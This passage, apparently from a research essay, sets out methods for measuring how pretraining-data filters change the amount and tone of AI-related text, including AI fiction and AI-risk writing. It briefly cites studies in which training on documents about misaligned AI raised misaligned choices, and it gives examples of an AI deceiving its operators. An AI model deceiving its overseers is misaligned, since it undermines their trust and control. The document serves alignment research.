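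| Content and assumed share of pool | Main category, share of pool (measured) | Amplification, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters (measured) | Category share if the content doubles | Would topic and format shares show it? (inferred) | Would register shares show it? (inferred) | Hand-labelled documents needed per corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction on AI risk, 0.02% | Science & Technology, 4.1% | 3.8 and 2.0 | 4.12% | No | No | 118,000 |
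| Fiction with AI characters, 0.05% | Creative Writing, 1.9% | 0.7 and 2.9 | 1.95% | No | No | 47,000 |
| Moral philosophy, 0.1% | Literature, 4.9% | 1.2 and 1.6 | 5.0% | No | No | 23,500 |
| Forum argument, 2% | Comment Section, 8.3% | 0.5 and 1.5 | 10.3% | A rise, but not its cause | A rise, but not its cause | 1,100 |
| First-person advice, 1% | Personal Blog, 22.9% | 0.7 and 1.1 | 23.9% | No | Possibly | 2,300 |

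**Non-fiction on AI risk** is the hardest case for category labels. It is rare, and it is spread across many formats and several topics because journalists, academics, bloggers and podcasters all produce it. Both filters increased the share of Science & Technology pages, but that increase could come entirely from pages on unrelated subjects such as biology and astronomy.

**Fiction with AI characters** falls under one format, Creative Writing. An auditor can narrow the search by counting pages that are also labelled Science & Technology. If topic and format were independent, these pages would make up about 0.08% of the pool (1.9% × 4.1%), and AI stories could be a large part of that. At the classifiers' average error rates on clear pages, mislabelled pages would add roughly 0.02 percentage points, so they would be a minority of the count. Wettig and colleagues published only separate shares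 for topics and formats, but anyone can count the pairs in their released pool. The count would still miss AI stories that the classifier labels as Social Life or Software.

**Moral philosophy** is split between Literature and several other topics. The Essential-Web subject codes come closest to a ready-made label, because Dewey numbers beginning with 17 cover ethics. An auditor could label samples of all three corpora with Essential-Web's small model, although Hojel and colleagues tested it on a broad mix of subjects, not on ethics in particular.

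**Forum argument** is common enough that doubling it would change the format shares, but a reader couldn't tell from the shares that argument had increased, because a comment section can be a debate, a string of thank-yous or help with a broken printer. The DCLM filter's positive examples include Reddit explanations, so it may have increased the share of comment sections by favouring threads in which people explain things to each other, without increasing the amount of argument.

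**First-person advice** is the only case where registers do better than formats. WebOrganizer mostly puts it in Personal Blog, its largest format. CORE has an advice subregister, so a doubling of first-person advice could show up there if the classifier recognises advice in comment threads and blogs that are mainly narrative.

A source classifier would not detect any of these doublings, because even the doubling in forum argument could raise its best possible accuracy by only one percentage point.

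### Scoring a collected sample

Quality-filter scores are much better suited to rare content, because the auditor can collect examples directly instead of relying on a random sample. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of all documents and 20% of those about AI risk, which doubles the share of AI-risk documents. At 5% significance and 80% power, about 85 AI-risk pages are enough to distinguish a 20% keep rate from a 10% one, if each page comes from a different website. Detecting the same doubling by hand-labelling random documents would take 118,000 documents from each corpus.

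But the 85 pages have to represent the AI-risk writing that is actually in the pool. Pages collected from LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a regular subject, will be long and careful essays. Most pages on the subject might be short news items, which the filter could treat quite differently. It is better to find pages by searching the pool itself, but then the sample will leave out any pages that the detector used for the search misses.

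This method also measures only the quality filter, not the cleaning rules or the choice of crawls.

### Detecting the content directly

The alternative is to build a detector for the content and run it on each corpus. The table compares four options. Its entries are judgements based on how the methods work, not published measurements, except for the classifier's speed, which is taken from the register classifier.

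| Detector | What it misses | False positives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Stories and arguments that use none of the listed words | Many, from words with several meanings | Very low, even for a whole corpus |
| Embedding search | Short passages in long documents | Pages on the same subject but of another kind | One pass of a small model over every page |
| Trained classifier | Kinds of text absent from its training examples | Few, if its examples include difficult negatives | Thousands of labelled pages, then about 100,000 GPU-hours for all of FineWeb |
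| Language model reading a sample | Least, if it reads whole documents | Probably fewest, but people must check | Tens of millions of tokens per corpus |

An embedding search retrieves the pages whose embeddings are closest to those of a few known examples. It can find a page about runaway machines even if the page never uses the term "AI". But embeddings mainly reflect a page's subject, so a search that starts from a story about a deceptive robot may mostly return news and product pages about robots.

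The estimate for running the trained classifier assumes 17 milliseconds per page, the speed of the register classifier, and about 21 billion documents in FineWeb. Processing several pages at once would lower it. A sample of a few million pages is enough for most comparisons, so there is little reason to label the whole corpus.

Combining detectors works better than choosing one. A blocklist is a poor measure, but it is useful as a screen because it discards about 90% of the text with little compute. Suppose AI fiction makes up 0.05% of one corpus and 0.1% of another, and the blocklist flags 9.3% of the documents in each, including all of these stories. The stories would then make up 0.5% and 1.1% of the flagged documents. To detect the doubling, a language model would need to classify about 4,300 flagged documents from each corpus, compared with 47,000 random ones. It should also classify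 a sample of the unflagged pages, as in the pregnancy study by Rafe and Das, to estimate how many stories the blocklist missed.

The unit of counting matters here too. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how newspapers and Twitter users discuss AI, analysed newspaper articles using only the text within two sentences of a search term, in extracts averaging 84 words. Models of the complete articles gave similar results but produced fewer AI-specific topics. An auditor who counts every token of an interview that mentions AI once will greatly overstate how much AI discourse a corpus contains, so the length of the relevant passages is worth recording as well.

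### Hostile and favourable depictions

A filter could change how a corpus portrays AI without changing the amount of AI discourse. Suppose one sample contains 70 documents about treacherous machines and 30 about trustworthy ones, and another contains 30 about treacherous machines and 70 about trustworthy ones. Counting the documents that match AI keywords gives 100 for both samples.

Adding negative words to the search does not solve this. The invented sentences "The AI deceives its operators" and "The AI never deceives its operators, even to save itself" both contain an intelligent entity and a negative verb, so the blocklist would flag both.

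Many of the aligned training documents by Tice and colleagues describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. One, which OpenAI reproduces, outlines a film in which an AI monitor must choose between "deception and truth" and chooses honesty. Aligned documents like this probably share much of their vocabulary with the misaligned ones, so a keyword count would treat the two sets as similar. Yet training on the aligned set cut misaligned choices to 9%, while training on the misaligned set raised them to 51%.

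A sentiment score could also mislead, because it may reflect the author's attitude instead of the AI's behaviour. For example, a writer who warns that AI may deceive people disapproves of deception but still describes an AI that deceives, and a film fan may write warmly about how frightening HAL 9000 is.

For each passage, a language model or a person should separately record how the AI behaves, what the author thinks of it, and whether the AI is real, fictional or predicted. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) claims that real examples of chatbots in pretraining text are overwhelmingly aligned, while discussion of future superintelligent AI focuses on misalignment. If so, a filter that favours news over speculation could improve the average portrayal of AI without selecting for tone. An auditor could use the separate labels to check both the paper's claim and whether the filter has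 this effect.

### A test with a known answer

No published study seems to have measured how any of these five kinds of content differs between FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. The closest figure is the 9.30% of DCLM data that the blocklist flagged. That figure covers only the filtered corpus, and there is no matching figure for the pool, so it does not show whether the DCLM filter raised or lowered the share of AI discourse.

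Before trusting such a measurement, an auditor can check the methods on a shift whose size is known. The labelled and scored pool that Wettig and colleagues released is a good place to do this. For stories with AI characters, the test could work like this:

1. Collect several thousand stories from many websites, have two people confirm what they are, and put them through the pool's extraction and cleaning steps. Record how many the cleaning rules remove.
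2. Score the survivors with both filters and give each a hidden identifier.
3. Add 1,000 of them to a random sample of a million documents from the pool.
4. Apply each filter at its usual cutoff and count the planted stories that remain. This gives the true retention rate.
5. Give the sample and the filtered selections to people who do not know the identifiers, and have them estimate the change with each method.

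The pool already contains some AI stories, so the auditor should also run every method before planting any, to see how much they find.

The test is more revealing with two sets of planted stories that have the same topic and format labels but different scores. Suppose the DCLM filter keeps 10% of the documents. The auditor chooses one set so that 400 of its 1,000 stories survive and another so that only 50 do. Filtering amplifies the first set by a factor of 4 and the second by 0.5. Leaving aside the AI stories already in the pool, the methods would give roughly these results:

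| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| True amplification | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Creative Writing's amplification, used as a stand-in | About 3 | Just under 3 |
| Detector with 85% sensitivity and 0.5% false positives, uncorrected | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The format shares are nearly the same for both sets because the planted stories are only a small part of Creative Writing. The detector gets the direction of both changes right but greatly understates their size. Correcting for its error rates would make the estimates more accurate if those rates are the same before and after filtering, which this test can also check.

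The auditor should also include decoys, such as reviews of robot vacuum cleaners and articles about electrical transformers, to see which detectors wrongly flag them. In another version of the test, the auditor could plant equal numbers of stories about trustworthy and treacherous AI, chosen so that the filter keeps mostly one kind. A keyword count would probably miss this shift, while a language model that labels the AI's behaviour would probably detect it.

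The planted stories should be written by people. The DCLM filter was trained partly on synthetic instructions and answers, so it may give machine-written fiction unusually high scores. *IdeaLens* (2026) uses a sample of about a million FineWeb documents with WebOrganizer labels, each checked for machine-written text by Pangram, an AI-text detector. The sample would be a convenient source of stories because it includes more than 26,000 Creative Writing pages that Pangram classified as entirely human-written. It would not work as the pool itself, because it contains only pages of at least 500 words in eight formats, which do not include Comment Section or Q&A Forum.

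The test doesn't require training any new language models, so most of the work is finding and labelling the pages. Each of the other four kinds of content would need its own planted sets, since a detector that finds stories about robots may still miss an argument about whether it is ever right to lie.
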